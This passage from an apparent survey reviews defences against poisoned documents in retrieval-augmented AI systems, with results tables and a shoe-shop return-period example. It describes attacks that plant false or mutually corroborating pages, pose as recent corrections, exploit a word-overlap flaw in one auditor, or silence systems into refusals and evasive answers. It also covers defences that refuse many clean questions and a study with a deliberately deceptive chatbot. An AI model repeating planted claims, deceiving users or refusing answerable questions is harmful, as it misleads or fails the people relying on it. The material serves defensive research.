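Suppose the shoe shop's assistant finds five pages about the return period. Four give it as 30 days, and a planted page gives it as 14 days. No other page supports the planted claim, so its S is 0. If its influence is 0.8, its risk is 0.8 × (1 − 0) = 0.8, and the auditor rejects it. Three of the other four pages support each claim of 30 days, so S for each is 0.75. With the same influence, the risk is 0.8 × (1 − 0.75) = 0.2, and the auditor approves the claim.

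The formula works less well for facts with a single source, because a document can have a large influence either when it is deceptive or when it is the only good source. If only the shop's returns page gave the period, its true claim would also have no support and a large influence, so the auditor would reject it. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) shows the same weakness in models that answer questions from an image and retrieved text. Its test treated the text as suspect if removing it changed the answer. Declining to answer in those cases made the remaining answers more accurate when the text was misleading. But when the text was right and the image was badly blurred, the test discarded about half of the questions.

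### Attack success and refusals

Yu and colleagues tested the system on five collections, with about 50 questions each. SciFact covers scientific claims and FiQA covers finance; the other three are Natural Questions, MS-MARCO and HotpotQA. A model trained for the purpose wrote the planted documents to remain effective after common processing steps such as paraphrasing. For comparison, the researchers ran RobustRAG, which answers separately from different groups of passages and then combines the answers.

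| Collection | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, RobustRAG | Attack success, Cordon-MAS | Clean questions that Cordon-MAS refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 62.0% | 44.0% | 2.0% | 26% |
| FiQA | 18.0% | 10.0% | 4.0% | 42% |
| Natural Questions | 8.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 50% |
| MS-MARCO | 20.9% | 9.3% | 4.7% | 21% |
| HotpotQA | 28.6% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 60% |
| Average | 27.5% | 14.3% | 2.1% | 40% |

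The researchers also tried leaving the documents in the prompt and telling the model to check them for contradictions, ignore suspicious information and say "I don't know" if in doubt. On SciFact and Natural Questions together, this cut attack success only from 34% to 24%. A two-step check cut it to 10%. The model first judged whether the retrieved documents were dangerous and, if so, then answered from its own knowledge without them. Users are evidently better protected when software acts on the model's judgement by removing the documents.

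Cordon-MAS has a low attack success rate, but it declined 40% of clean questions on average. It declined most often on HotpotQA, where questions depend on connections between documents that the extractor can miss because it handles each document separately. The system also took 2.2 times as long as an undefended one and cost 2.8 times as much.

When Cordon-MAS did answer, it was right more often than the undefended system. Counting the questions it didn't answer, Yu and colleagues estimate that it got about 49% of clean questions right, compared with about 53% for the undefended system, which they say was wrong on the other 47%. In their detailed results for three collections, the undefended system did better than this estimate. It was right on 60% of questions on average, wrong on 12–30%, and partly correct on the rest.

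The averages combine collections with very different results. Cordon-MAS answered about 64% of all SciFact questions correctly (the share it answered multiplied by its accuracy on them), compared with 46% for the undefended system. The same calculation gives 39% on Natural Questions, compared with 66% undefended, and 64% on MS-MARCO, compared with 67%. Wrong answers fell to 3–4% of all questions in each collection. For a medical service, that reduction would justify the refusals, but the shoe shop's customers might not accept an assistant that refused four in ten ordinary questions.

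The refusal rate also depends heavily on the instructions. An earlier version answered only 14% of clean SciFact questions, and rewording the instructions raised this to 74%.

### How far to trust the 2.1%

The 2.1% average comes from five successful attacks in 241 questions. Chance could easily have produced a figure anywhere from 0.8% to 4.8%, and other results in the same paper are less favourable.

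When Yu and colleagues tested the effect of removing components one at a time, attacks on the full system succeeded 6% of the time on average, more often than in the main test. Averaging over two runs doesn't explain the difference, because the first run used the same random seed as the main test and still gave nearly 5%. The undefended rate on SciFact also varies from 43% to 62% between tests with the same seed and model. The researchers later drew a new sample of about 100 SciFact questions. The attack succeeded on 46.9% of them with the original auditor, 26.5% with an improved one, and 65.3% with no defence. They consider 26.5% a more reliable estimate for SciFact than the 2% in the main results.

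A low rate can also result from the extractor missing poisoned text, rather than the auditor rejecting it. Only 28% of the poisoned documents that the system retrieved produced any claims. The auditor rejected 86% of those claims, but the extractor had already left out most of the poison, perhaps by accident. A more thorough extractor could help the system answer more clean questions, but it could also pass more false claims to the auditor.

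Yu and colleagues report that, with the contradiction instruction, the model endorsed the attacker's claim in 24% of replies and said "I don't know" in 82%. These add up to 106%, so at least 6% of replies were counted as both, even though the judge had instructions to count "I don't know" as a rejection. Presumably these replies said "I don't know" but still repeated the claim in a hedged form, which the judge counted as endorsement. At most 18% of replies can have endorsed the claim without saying "I don't know". The instruction may therefore have prevented more outright false answers than the fall from 34% to 24% suggests, but it did so mainly by making the model decline to answer.

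### Whether a model can inspect text without being influenced

Yu and colleagues argue that no instruction could fully solve the problem. Nearly all language models are transformers, which compute each new word from a weighted mix of the words before it. To judge whether a passage is suspicious, the model has to give it some weight, and the passage then affects everything the model computes afterwards. Instructions can lower that weight but can't guarantee that it is zero. The researchers call this an informal observation rather than a theorem.

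A flagged document still has some effect on the model's computation, but it need not change the answer. A model that reads "14 days" on a planted page, compares it with four other pages and answers "30 days" had to process the planted claim to reject it. Some models reject bad text reliably in some settings. For example, o3 and o4-mini usually gave the reliable source's answer in the SMeL Test, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never switched to the answer of a source labelled 20% reliable. The evidence in *Cordon-MAS* that instructions are not enough comes from one model, DeepSeek-Chat, and two sets of instructions.

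The same argument applies to Cordon-MAS. Its extractor is a language model that reads the poisoned text, and its writer reads claims taken from that text. The extractor is told to copy factual statements word for word where possible, so a short planted sentence could reach the writer almost unchanged.

Separation alone seems to do little against false claims. In the test with components removed, the writer still saw no raw documents when the auditor was taken out, but attacks succeeded 41% of the time on average. That is higher than the 27.5% for the undefended system in the main results, although the inconsistencies between the tests make the comparison rough. Most of the protection seems to come from comparing claims across sources.

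### False claims in the right form

Separation should work best against hidden instructions and persuasive writing. A command addressed to the model isn't a factual claim about the question, so the extractor should leave it out. Reducing a sentence to an entity, a relation and an object also removes phrases such as "experts now agree". But Yu and colleagues didn't test hidden instructions, and a successful one could still make the extractor write a false claim.

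The conversion does not remove plain falsehoods. "The return period is 14 days" fits the format as well as the true statement does, so the auditor has to rely on whether other documents agree. An attacker can supply those documents too, and when several planted documents supported one another, 70.3% of the false claims passed the audit. Yu and colleagues also give final success rates of 8–10% for this attack, but they calculated these by scaling other results rather than by judging actual replies.

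In another test, each question had five planted documents that presented the false claim as a recent correction. The attack succeeded on 62% of SciFact questions with no defence and on 60% with the original auditor, so comparing sources gave almost no protection.

The audit can also count disagreement as support. Its published rule treats two claims about the same entity and relation as agreeing if their objects share more than half of their distinct words. "14 days from delivery" and "30 days from delivery" share three of their five distinct words, so the genuine page would count as support for the planted one. Comparing numbers separately would fix this case.

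The improved auditor also checks whether a claim is plausible given what the model learned in training. This cut the success rate of the false corrections on SciFact from 60% to 26%. The check works for published science, which the training data may cover, but not for private facts such as the shoe shop's return period. Yu and colleagues recommend adding evidence from outside the collection, such as origin checks or a database that people have verified.

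## Comparing answers from separate documents and declining when they disagree

When a model reads all the retrieved documents in one prompt, a planted one can affect how it treats the rest. The system can instead have the model answer from each document separately and combine the answers. A planted document can then change only one of those answers. If few enough retrieved documents are planted, researchers can sometimes prove that the final answer stays right.

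The method needs several independent documents that contain the answer. Without them, a cautious system has to decline. Attackers can also plant documents that make it decline.

### Answering from one document at a time

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method as RobustRAG. The system splits the retrieved passages into groups, usually of one passage each. The model answers the question from each group separately, or outputs "I don't know" if the group contains nothing relevant.

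For multiple-choice questions, software counts the answers. Free-text answers are harder to count because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two ways of dealing with this.

The keyword method extracts the distinct keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. A keyword survives if its count reaches the threshold

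μ = min(α · n, β)

Here n is the number of answers other than "I don't know". The model then writes the final answer from the surviving keywords, without seeing any passage. A planted passage can add only one to a keyword's count, however often it repeats the word.

For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. With ten passages, if six or more produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two answers to pass the filter. If five or fewer do, one answer is enough, so the attacker's keywords also reach the final step. The filter is therefore weakest when few passages address the question.

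The other method builds the answer word by word. At each step, the model reads each passage separately and calculates a probability for every possible next word. Software adds up each word's probabilities across the passages and picks the word with the highest total. A probability can't exceed 1, so one planted passage can raise a word's total by at most 1. For long answers, if the top two totals are close, the system uses the word the model would have chosen without any passages. This method needs access to the model's probabilities, while the keyword method works with any model.

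### What the certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that an answer keeps a stated quality if at most a given number of retrieved documents are poisoned. RobustRAG's certificate holds against an attacker who knows the whole system and the user's question and can write anything in the planted passages, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It assumes a limit on the number of planted passages, and it can only help if enough of the other passages support the right answer.

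A simplified vote shows how this works. Suppose the shoe shop's assistant fetches ten documents about the return period. Of these, c support the right answer, w support one particular wrong answer, and the rest give no answer. An attacker then replaces m of the ten. In the worst case, all the replaced documents supported the right answer and all the new ones support the wrong one. The right answer is certain to win when

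c − m > w + m

If seven documents give 30 days and none gives 14, then c = 7 and w = 0. The answer of 30 days still wins by four votes to three if an attacker replaces three of the documents with ones that give 14 days, but it loses by three to four if the attacker replaces four.

In this calculation, the attacker chooses which documents to replace. Xiang and colleagues mostly study an attacker who adds passages, which push out only the lowest-ranked documents. If the three documents without an answer ranked lowest, four planted documents would push out those three and one with the right answer. The right answer would then win by six votes to four.

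Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on ten passages, one of them planted. Without an attack, Mistral 7B correctly answered 71% of the questions about recent news in RealtimeQA with the keyword method and 69% with no defence. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay right whatever the attacker planted. On Natural Questions, they could prove this for 26–36% of the questions, depending on the model and method. The share reached 69–71% on multiple-choice questions, where the votes are easy to count.

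Results against actual attacks were much better than the certified figures. With one planted passage, the keyword method answered 72% of RealtimeQA questions correctly, and the attack succeeded on 15%. Without the defence, attacks using hidden instructions succeeded on 66% of questions and those using false facts on 80%. Accuracy against the worst possible attack is presumably between 38% and 72%.

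An operator can't check whether a live answer is among the certified 38%, because computing the certificate requires passages known to be clean and the correct answer to compare with. The 38% figure describes how the method performs on a test set.

However, the same inequality can be applied to the votes on a live question to check whether planted documents could have decided the answer. Suppose the leading answer has a votes, the next has b, and at most m of the documents are planted. In the worst case, all m support the leader and replaced documents that supported the runner-up. The leader would still have won without the attack if a − m > b + m, which means a lead of more than 2m votes.

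Larger groups give the model more text for each answer but make the vote easier to corrupt. Word-by-word answering with single passages reduced Mistral's accuracy on RealtimeQA from 69% to 62%. Groups of three recovered the loss, but ten passages then make only four groups, so one planted passage corrupts a quarter of the votes. With either group size, the certificate no longer holds when five of the ten passages are planted. RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an undefended system. It calls the model once per group, but the calls are short and can run in parallel.

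### Where the vote fails

In a data void, there may be no clean votes. If one planted page makes a claim and nine irrelevant pages yield "I don't know", the false answer wins one vote to none. If only one genuine page gives the answer, c is 1 and the formula gives a tolerance of zero planted documents, because a single false page can tie the vote.

Comparing answers can fail when an attacker plants more pages supporting the same wrong answer than the method assumes. When PoisonedRAG's five planted passages filled all five retrieved places, no way of counting votes could have recovered the right answer. An operator can reduce this risk by retrieving more documents and allowing one vote per website owner instead of one per page. But an attacker can register several websites, and genuine sites often copy each other, so even their votes may not be independent.

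Agreement among sources also doesn't make a claim true. Suppose the shop really cuts its return period to 14 days and publishes one new notice, while seven old pages still give 30. The old, now wrong, period wins seven votes to one, and the formula shows that it would still win if an attacker replaced two documents. The researchers avoid this problem in tests because they know the correct answers. An operator would need dates, or a designated page that overrides the others.

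Questions that need facts from several documents are a further problem, because each passage alone might not contain enough to answer them. Xiang and colleagues studied only questions that one passage could answer and suggest splitting harder ones into parts.

### Using contradictions and search rank

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses the separate answers to decide which documents the model should read, instead of building the final answer from them.

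1. The model answers from each document separately, and the system drops documents that yield "I don't know".
2. A smaller network compares every pair of answers and estimates the probability that they contradict each other. The system treats a pair as contradictory if this is above 50%.
3. Software finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked documents.
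4. The model reads the original documents in that set together and writes the answer.

In one example, two of five documents are planted. Documents 1, 2 and 3 are consistent with each other, and so are documents 1, 2 and 5. The system chooses the first three because document 3 ranks above document 5.

The model keeps the full text of the chosen documents, which helps most with long answers. In a test where Llama 3.2 3B wrote short biographies, another model scored the results at 73 out of 100 with ReliabilityRAG and 56 with RobustRAG. The undefended system also scored 73 when there was no attack.

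The table shows the share of Natural Questions answered correctly when one of ten documents contained a hidden instruction.

| Model and defence | No attack | Planted document ranked first | Planted document ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no defence | 67% | 31% | 41% |
| GPT-4o-mini, RobustRAG | 60% | 58% | 59% |
| GPT-4o-mini, ReliabilityRAG | 66% | 60% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B, no defence | 56% | 40% | 14% |
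| Mistral 7B, RobustRAG | 46% | 44% | 44% |
| Mistral 7B, ReliabilityRAG | 60% | 55% | 58% |

ReliabilityRAG almost entirely avoided RobustRAG's main weakness, which was losing accuracy when there was no attack. It needs one extra model call per document. With ten documents and Mistral 7B, the typical time per question rose from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds.

The guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's. Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of a poisoned document surviving shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows, assuming that at most a fifth are poisoned and that the network checking for contradictions makes few enough errors. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic and relies on having many documents, and the network's error rate on text written by an attacker is hard to know. The proof also assumes that each document affects the model the same way alone as alongside others.

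Search rank is useful only if attackers find it hard to reach the top. For systems that fetch 50 documents, Shen and colleagues use a faster version that repeatedly samples pairs of documents, favouring those ranked higher. A planted document was in the final selection for fewer than 1% of questions when ranked last, but for 61% when ranked first. The researchers argue that search engine developers have spent two decades making top results hard to manipulate. A simple retriever that compares vectors has no such protection. When Shafran and colleagues planted one document per question in such systems, it ranked first for 82% of Natural Questions and 50% of MS-MARCO questions.

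When a question has several reasonable answers, there is no majority answer to find. ReliabilityRAG would favour whichever view the top results supported. Shen and colleagues suggest a future version could present the different views or ask the user what they meant.

### Removing the documents that stand apart

Calling the model once per document is expensive, and Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, avoid it by comparing documents inside a separate encoder. The encoder processes the question alone and then again with each document, and the system records how far each document shifts the encoder's internal numbers. It subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the subject that all the documents share. It then finds the geometric median of what remains:

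c = arg min Σ ‖x − zᵢ‖

Here zᵢ is the remaining shift for document i, and c is the point x with the smallest total distance to all the zᵢ. A few extreme documents can move an average a long way but have a limited effect on c. The system discards documents whose shifts point in a different direction from c or from those of their nearest neighbours. It passes at most half of the documents, such as five out of ten, to the model that writes the answer.

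Quan and colleagues prove that this removes every poisoned document if three conditions hold. Poisoned documents must make up less than half of those retrieved, the encoder must place the clean ones close together, and it must place the poisoned ones far enough away. Checking the last two conditions for a live question would require knowing which documents were poisoned. The proof therefore shows when the method should work, but an operator can't use it to confirm that the method has worked on a particular answer.

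In the main tests, the PoisonedRAG attack planted one of ten documents. The table shows average results across Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, with 100 questions from each.

| Model | Correct without attack: no defence | RobustRAG | RAGSentinel | Attack success: no defence | RobustRAG | RAGSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75% | 69% | 73% | 45% | 15% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80% | 67% | 68% | 40% | 12% | 5% |
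| Qwen 2.5 7B | 72% | 65% | 69% | 45% | 22% | 9% |

RAGSentinel had the lowest attack success rate with all three models, but it lowered Llama's accuracy by 12 percentage points when there was no attack. On HotpotQA, Llama's accuracy fell from 76% to 61%, perhaps because the system discarded documents needed for the answer. With TrustRAG, described earlier, Llama's average accuracy stayed at 80% and the attack succeeded on 12% of questions. TrustRAG relies partly on the model's own knowledge, which helps with the public facts in these tests.

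RAGSentinel took about one second per question, compared with half a second for the undefended system and around three for RobustRAG. With two planted documents, the attack success rate stayed below 14%. When four or five of the ten documents were planted, RAGSentinel gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one. Attacks tailored to the method raised the success rate only slightly, but Quan and colleagues assumed that the attacker had no access to the encoder.

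*PRA-RAG* (2026) reports attack success as low as 1% for another method that combines results from groups of passages. The method's certificate limits how far planted passages can shift a numerical representation of the text, but it doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. Results like these also depend on the attack. Zhurekbay and colleagues tried five defences that act when the system answers, and each let some attacks succeed in some settings.

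### Long answers and the model's own knowledge

A long answer contains many claims, and the sources may agree on some but not on others. Eletter, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, therefore compare individual sentences. A small network checks whether sentences from different documents support or contradict each other, and the system also searches for evidence against the most prominent claims. Each claim c then gets a score:

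s(c) = log(1 + n) + 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × r

Here n is the number of claims that support a given claim, trust is a rough rating of that claim's website, and r is its retrieval score. The system removes claims step by step to leave a well-supported and consistent set. If over 98% of the remaining links between claims are contradictions, or the claims come from fewer than two web domains, the system rejects all the retrieved text. The model then answers from its own knowledge, with instructions to be open about uncertainty. Otherwise the model answers from the remaining claims and cites them.

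Eletter and colleagues tested MIRAGE on four collections of questions that need long answers. They altered none, half or all of the 20 retrieved passages. The scores below are for GPT-4o-mini and run from 0 to 100. Answers score higher when they make more claims supported by web searches and fewer unsupported ones.

| Altered passages | Ordinary retrieval | MIRAGE | Questions for which MIRAGE used the retrieved text |
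|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 88 | 87% |
| Half | 54 | 83 | 49% |
| All | 40 | 78 | 0% |

The last row mostly measures the model's own knowledge. Without retrieval, GPT-4o-mini scored 76, and Eletter and colleagues attribute the small difference to removing bad text and to more cautious instructions. How well this fallback works depends on the model's knowledge of the subject. On biographies, MIRAGE scored 62 with every passage altered, while ordinary retrieval from clean passages scored 85. The shoe shop's return period isn't in the model's training data, so the fallback for that question should be to decline.

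The test also favours methods that look for contradictions, because each passage was altered separately and the false statements often contradicted one another. A real attacker could put the same false story on pages at two domains, which could satisfy both conditions for using the retrieved text. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated falsehoods may appear trustworthy.

MIRAGE adds little direct overhead. It calls the answering model once per question and runs an average of 55 to 128 comparisons on a local network, depending on the condition. When half of the passages in this task were altered, RobustRAG scored lower than ordinary retrieval on three of the four collections with GPT-4o-mini, but higher on all four with Qwen3 8B.

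### No evidence and conflicting evidence

When none of these methods produces a well-supported answer, the system should decline to answer, but the next step depends on the reason. If no document gives the return period, the customer should ask the shop. If one page gives 30 days and another gives 14, one of them may be planted, and someone should find out which is right.

Separate answers make it easy to distinguish missing information from disagreement, such as nine documents returning "I don't know" versus five supporting one answer and four another. A single prompt with all ten documents can hide this difference. Under the vote formula, the operator picks m, the number of planted documents to withstand, and the system answers only if the leading answer is ahead by more than 2m votes. The table applies this rule to ten documents with m = 1, so the system needs a lead of at least three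 votes.

| Documents giving 30 days | Documents giving 14 days | Documents without an answer | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 3 | Answer "30 days" |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | Decline: the sources conflict |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | Decline: too little evidence |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | Decline: no evidence |

The third row causes the most trouble in a company's own collection, because voting is the wrong way to check a fact that has only one source. The shop can exempt its official returns page from the rule and check the page's origin instead.

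Documents can also disagree when none of them is poisoned. The shop might allow 30 days for full-price shoes and 14 for sale items, so each answer is correct for some customers. Asking "Did you buy them in the sale?" is then better than refusing to answer. The system can also give both answers with their sources, though this repeats the attacker's claim if one of them is false.

Some designs leave this decision to the model. MIRAGE prompts the model to stop and report the problem if the claims are insufficient or in conflict. Such an instruction is easy to add, but its effect depends on the model and, as with Cordon-MAS's refusals, on the wording. A rule in software is more predictable, although it still depends on whether the model reads each document correctly.

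### The cost of wrong answers and refusals

How cautious the system should be depends on the harm a wrong answer does compared with a refusal. Let a refusal cost 1 unit and a wrong answer L units, and let p be the probability that the answer is right. Answering then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L, so the system should answer when

p > 1 − 1/L

If a wrong answer is twice as bad as a refusal, the system should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad, the threshold rises to 95%.

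Common test scores obscure the choice between answering and declining. Measured by accuracy alone, a refusal scores no better than a wrong answer, so a system gains nothing by declining. The attack success rate, by contrast, does not penalize refusals at all.

Suppose two versions of an assistant each get 1,000 questions, with the invented results below.

| | Always answers | Declines when unsure |
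|---|---|---|
| Right | 900 | 700 |
| Wrong | 100 | 20 |
| Declined | 0 | 280 |
| Total cost if L = 2 | 200 | 320 |
| Total cost if L = 20 | 2,000 | 680 |

The cautious version is better only if a wrong answer is more than 3.5 times as bad as a refusal, so an operator may want to use it only for high-stakes questions.

As with screening, small losses on clean questions add up when attacks are rare. Suppose attackers target one in 1,000 of 100,000 questions. At the average rates in *RAGSentinel*, the defence would prevent about 36 of 40 successful attacks with Llama and lose about 12,000 right answers on clean questions. With Mistral, it would prevent about 39 of 45 and lose about 2,300. That is over 300 right answers lost per prevented attack with Llama and about 60 with Mistral. The balance is better if attacks are more common or if the lost answers become refusals instead of new mistakes.

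### Documents planted to cause refusals

An attacker may prefer no answer to a false one. A business might want to keep bad reviews out of AI summaries, or a person might want to hide news reports about their past. A refusal is also less suspicious than a false answer because it contains no claim to check, and models often decline for ordinary reasons.

Shafran and colleagues tested this in *Machine Against the RAG* (USENIX Security 2025) with one planted document per question. They used 100 questions each from Natural Questions and MS-MARCO and six small or medium-sized open models. The planted document stopped the system from answering between 28% and 73% of the questions it had answered before the attack, depending on the model, the retriever and the type of refusal. The system retrieved the planted document for over 97% of the targeted questions and never for the others.

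There is little evidence on larger models. In a test with ten questions per model, the attack blocked answers to three questions with GPT-4o-mini, one with GPT-4o and three with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Documents made for one open model rarely worked on another, with success rates of 19% or less. These models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to current systems.

Shafran and colleagues found that models with higher scores on an existing safety benchmark were easier to silence. They suggest that such benchmarks partly reward reluctance to answer, which the attack exploits. They argue that resistance to silencing should itself count as a measure of safety.

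A planted document can also make an answer useless without causing an open refusal. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) planted documents designed to produce fluent replies that discuss the question but don't commit to an answer, often by citing a conflict between sources that doesn't exist. For example, a reply about the song "Hotel California" might discuss it at length without saying where it came from. With one planted document per question, the attack worked for 80–98% of questions on three older open models, and fewer than 15% of replies were open refusals.

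Retrieving more documents didn't help. On Natural Questions with Llama 2 7B, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with four documents and 99% with ten. A screen for improbable wording did little better than chance on the same dataset. Users would probably blame gaps in the documents, and an operator who counts only explicit refusals would miss the problem.

Answering from each document separately should protect better against vague documents, because each one can affect only its own answer. If seven documents give 30 days and one of them becomes vague, six answers still give 30 days and none give a different figure. RobustRAG's certificate also covers this case, since it guarantees the right answer whatever the planted passage contains.

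But a strict rule for declining makes it easier again for an attacker to silence the system. Suppose an attacker replaces some of the seven documents that give 30 days with pages that give 14. If the answer with the most votes always wins, the attacker has to replace four documents to get the false answer. If the system answers only when one answer leads by at least three votes, the attacker has to replace five, but replacing three is enough to make the system decline. When only three documents give the true answer, adding one false page reduces the lead to two, so the system declines.

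Declining when documents disagree turns some false answers into refusals. A refusal is often better than a false answer, but it can still do harm. For example, a customer who can't find out the return period may miss the deadline. An operator who sets a limit on successful attacks should also set one on refusals to questions that the clean documents can answer, and test that limit with documents planted to cause such refusals.

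## What users do with warnings, hedges and citations

If a false answer gets past every screen and comparison, only the reader can stop it from doing harm. Operators try to help readers with disclaimers, cautious wording and links to sources, but in experiments these help less than an operator might hope. People often accept wrong answers without checking them, and general warnings change people's opinion of a chatbot more than they reduce its influence. Warnings about a particular claim look more promising, but the system has to identify which claim is doubtful.

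None of the experiments below used documents planted by an attacker. Most tested something similar, such as wrong answers, misleading articles or citations that didn't fit, and one tested flattery.

### A helpful assistant that turns deceptive

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) had 917 people in the United States and Britain answer questions about online videos on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submarine. Each person answered three questions in each of three rounds.

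One group had only the videos. A second group also had a chatbot that could process them, built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The third group had the same chatbot, but in the last round the researchers instructed it to give plausible wrong answers. Over 90% of its replies were then wrong. The table shows the approximate share of correct answers for videos of one to five minutes. Some figures come from adding or subtracting the differences the researchers report.

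| Help available | Had watched the part with the answer | Had not watched it |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86% | 50% |
| Videos and a helpful assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Videos and a deceptive assistant | 81% | about 20% |

For both short and long videos, the deceptive assistant lowered accuracy by 29 to 32 percentage points when people hadn't watched the relevant part, and by 5 to 9 points when they had. Their confidence hardly changed, averaging about 4.5 out of 5 in every group. In the deceptive round, people hadn't watched the relevant part for 45% of their answers about short videos and 60% of their answers about long ones.

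People chose what to watch, so the two columns may partly compare careful people with less careful ones. But the situation resembles a poisoned answer in that the assistant had been right for two rounds and users had no warning that it had changed.

The main difference is that the video contradicted the false answer. A reader who checks a poisoned answer by opening the page it cites will find the same false claim there. The loss of 5 to 9 points is therefore closer to a best case, in which the reader has a genuine source at hand.

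A summary can also sway people when ordinary search results appear on the same page. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Compared with people who saw no summary, readers' attitudes moved towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers typically vary). The shift was larger when the summary was at the top of the page rather than in the middle. Summaries that stressed benefits had more effect on people who knew less about the issue. The experiment involved no poisoning, but it resembles an attack that slants opinions. A planted page is also likely to dominate answers on the subjects people know little about.

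### Links that raise trust without being opened

Citations should let readers catch a bad answer, but they also make answers more convincing. In *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral showed text from Google's AI Overviews to a representative sample of 4,927 American adults. The text answered nine questions, such as how often adults need vaccines and whether gun control affects crime. Some saw the text alone and others saw it with links. The links increased trust in the text and willingness to share it, and invalid or invented links had as much effect as valid ones.

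People who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the page, so links encouraged some closer reading. Li and Aral measured trust and sharing, but not whether people could tell true statements from false ones.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. Each reply had zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to pages relevant to the reply, while others got citations to random pages taken from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each reply from 1 to 10.

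Citations raised trust, and one citation raised it about as much as five. Random citations were less convincing than relevant ones, which seems to conflict with Li and Aral's result. The results may differ because a random page is often about another subject, which its URL can reveal, while an invented link can look relevant.

Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 replies, or 9.8%. This figure overstates careful reading, because the researchers counted hovering over a citation to see its address as a check. Participants trusted a reply less when they checked its citations. When they checked random citations, average trust was 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for replies with no citations. Checking may not have caused the lower trust, since people who already doubted a reply may have been more likely to check it.

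Opening a cited page can reveal that it doesn't support the answer, but a planted page does support it. A parent who checks the answer about Ulvexa, the invented children's supplement mentioned earlier, would find a page that confirms the whole answer. Opening a planted page helps only if something about it looks wrong, as with the joke article about Donald Trump and rabies.

Citations would be more useful against poisoning if they included the site owner's name, the page's date and the number of independent sources that make the same claim. A bare number in brackets makes an answer look well researched even when its only source is a single three-week-old page.

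### Who checks an answer

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot's answers, half of them wrong. One question asked which investment firm had committed $5 billion to a fund focused on India in 2025. No firm had, but the chatbot's wrong answer was BlackRock. Participants could open a web search with a button beside the chatbot or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

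Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 visited none. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to visit ordinary websites. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong had no measurable effect on whether people checked it, so an operator can't assume that readers will look more closely at wrong answers.

Checking didn't reliably help either. People who visited more ordinary websites weren't more accurate, although those who consulted other AI tools were. Yazan and colleagues picked subjects on which search results are misleading and took the chatbot's wrong answers from those results, which may explain this pattern. The experiment is one of the closer parallels to poisoning because a reader who searched the web could find the same false claim again.

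Only 1% of the ordinary websites people visited were ones the chatbot had linked to. This is somewhat encouraging, because a reader who runs a new search is more likely to find independent information than one who follows the link to a planted page. In a data void, though, the new search may return the same page.

These participants probably checked more often than people do in everyday life, because they had a search button in front of them, were in a study about answering questions, and earned a small reward for accuracy. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026, *When Should I Trust This?*), 39 said they never verified chatbot answers and 14 said they always did. The rest said they checked some of the time, most often by searching online or reading the chatbot's sources. These are self-reports, and the 9.8% in Ding and colleagues' experiment suggests that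 "some of the time" could mean rarely.

A chatbot's tone can also affect how readily people accept its mistakes. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants whose chatbot used emojis and friendly phrases agreed with its wrong answers more often than those whose chatbot was neutral. An operator can at least avoid that effect by keeping answers plain.

### General warnings

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. In the largest recent test of such notices, which concerned flattery, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot that always took their side (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*). Three of the four groups saw a banner above the conversation throughout, and the fourth saw none.

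The table shows the difference between each banner and no banner, in standard deviations. The researchers measured several opinions of the chatbot, including moral trust. The last two columns show the chatbot's influence.

| Content of the banner | Moral trust in the chatbot | Belief of having been in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is AI, not human | no clear change | −0.05 | +0.03 |
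| It is AI and may agree with you even when you are wrong | −0.18 | −0.08 | +0.06 |
| The same, plus a warning of harm to relationships and well-being | −0.16 | −0.09 | −0.01 |

The two longer banners made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less interested in using it again. Each change in the last two columns could be due to chance.

The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests, because the effects on trust were also small. A modest benefit also remains possible, because the plausible range for the effect on people's belief that they were right extends to a reduction of about 0.2, which is larger than the 0.15 that Ibrahim and colleagues had set as the smallest effect of interest.

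This is only indirect evidence about poisoned answers, because the participants were discussing their own behaviour and had no fact to look up. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may be harder to discount than a false claim about the outside world.

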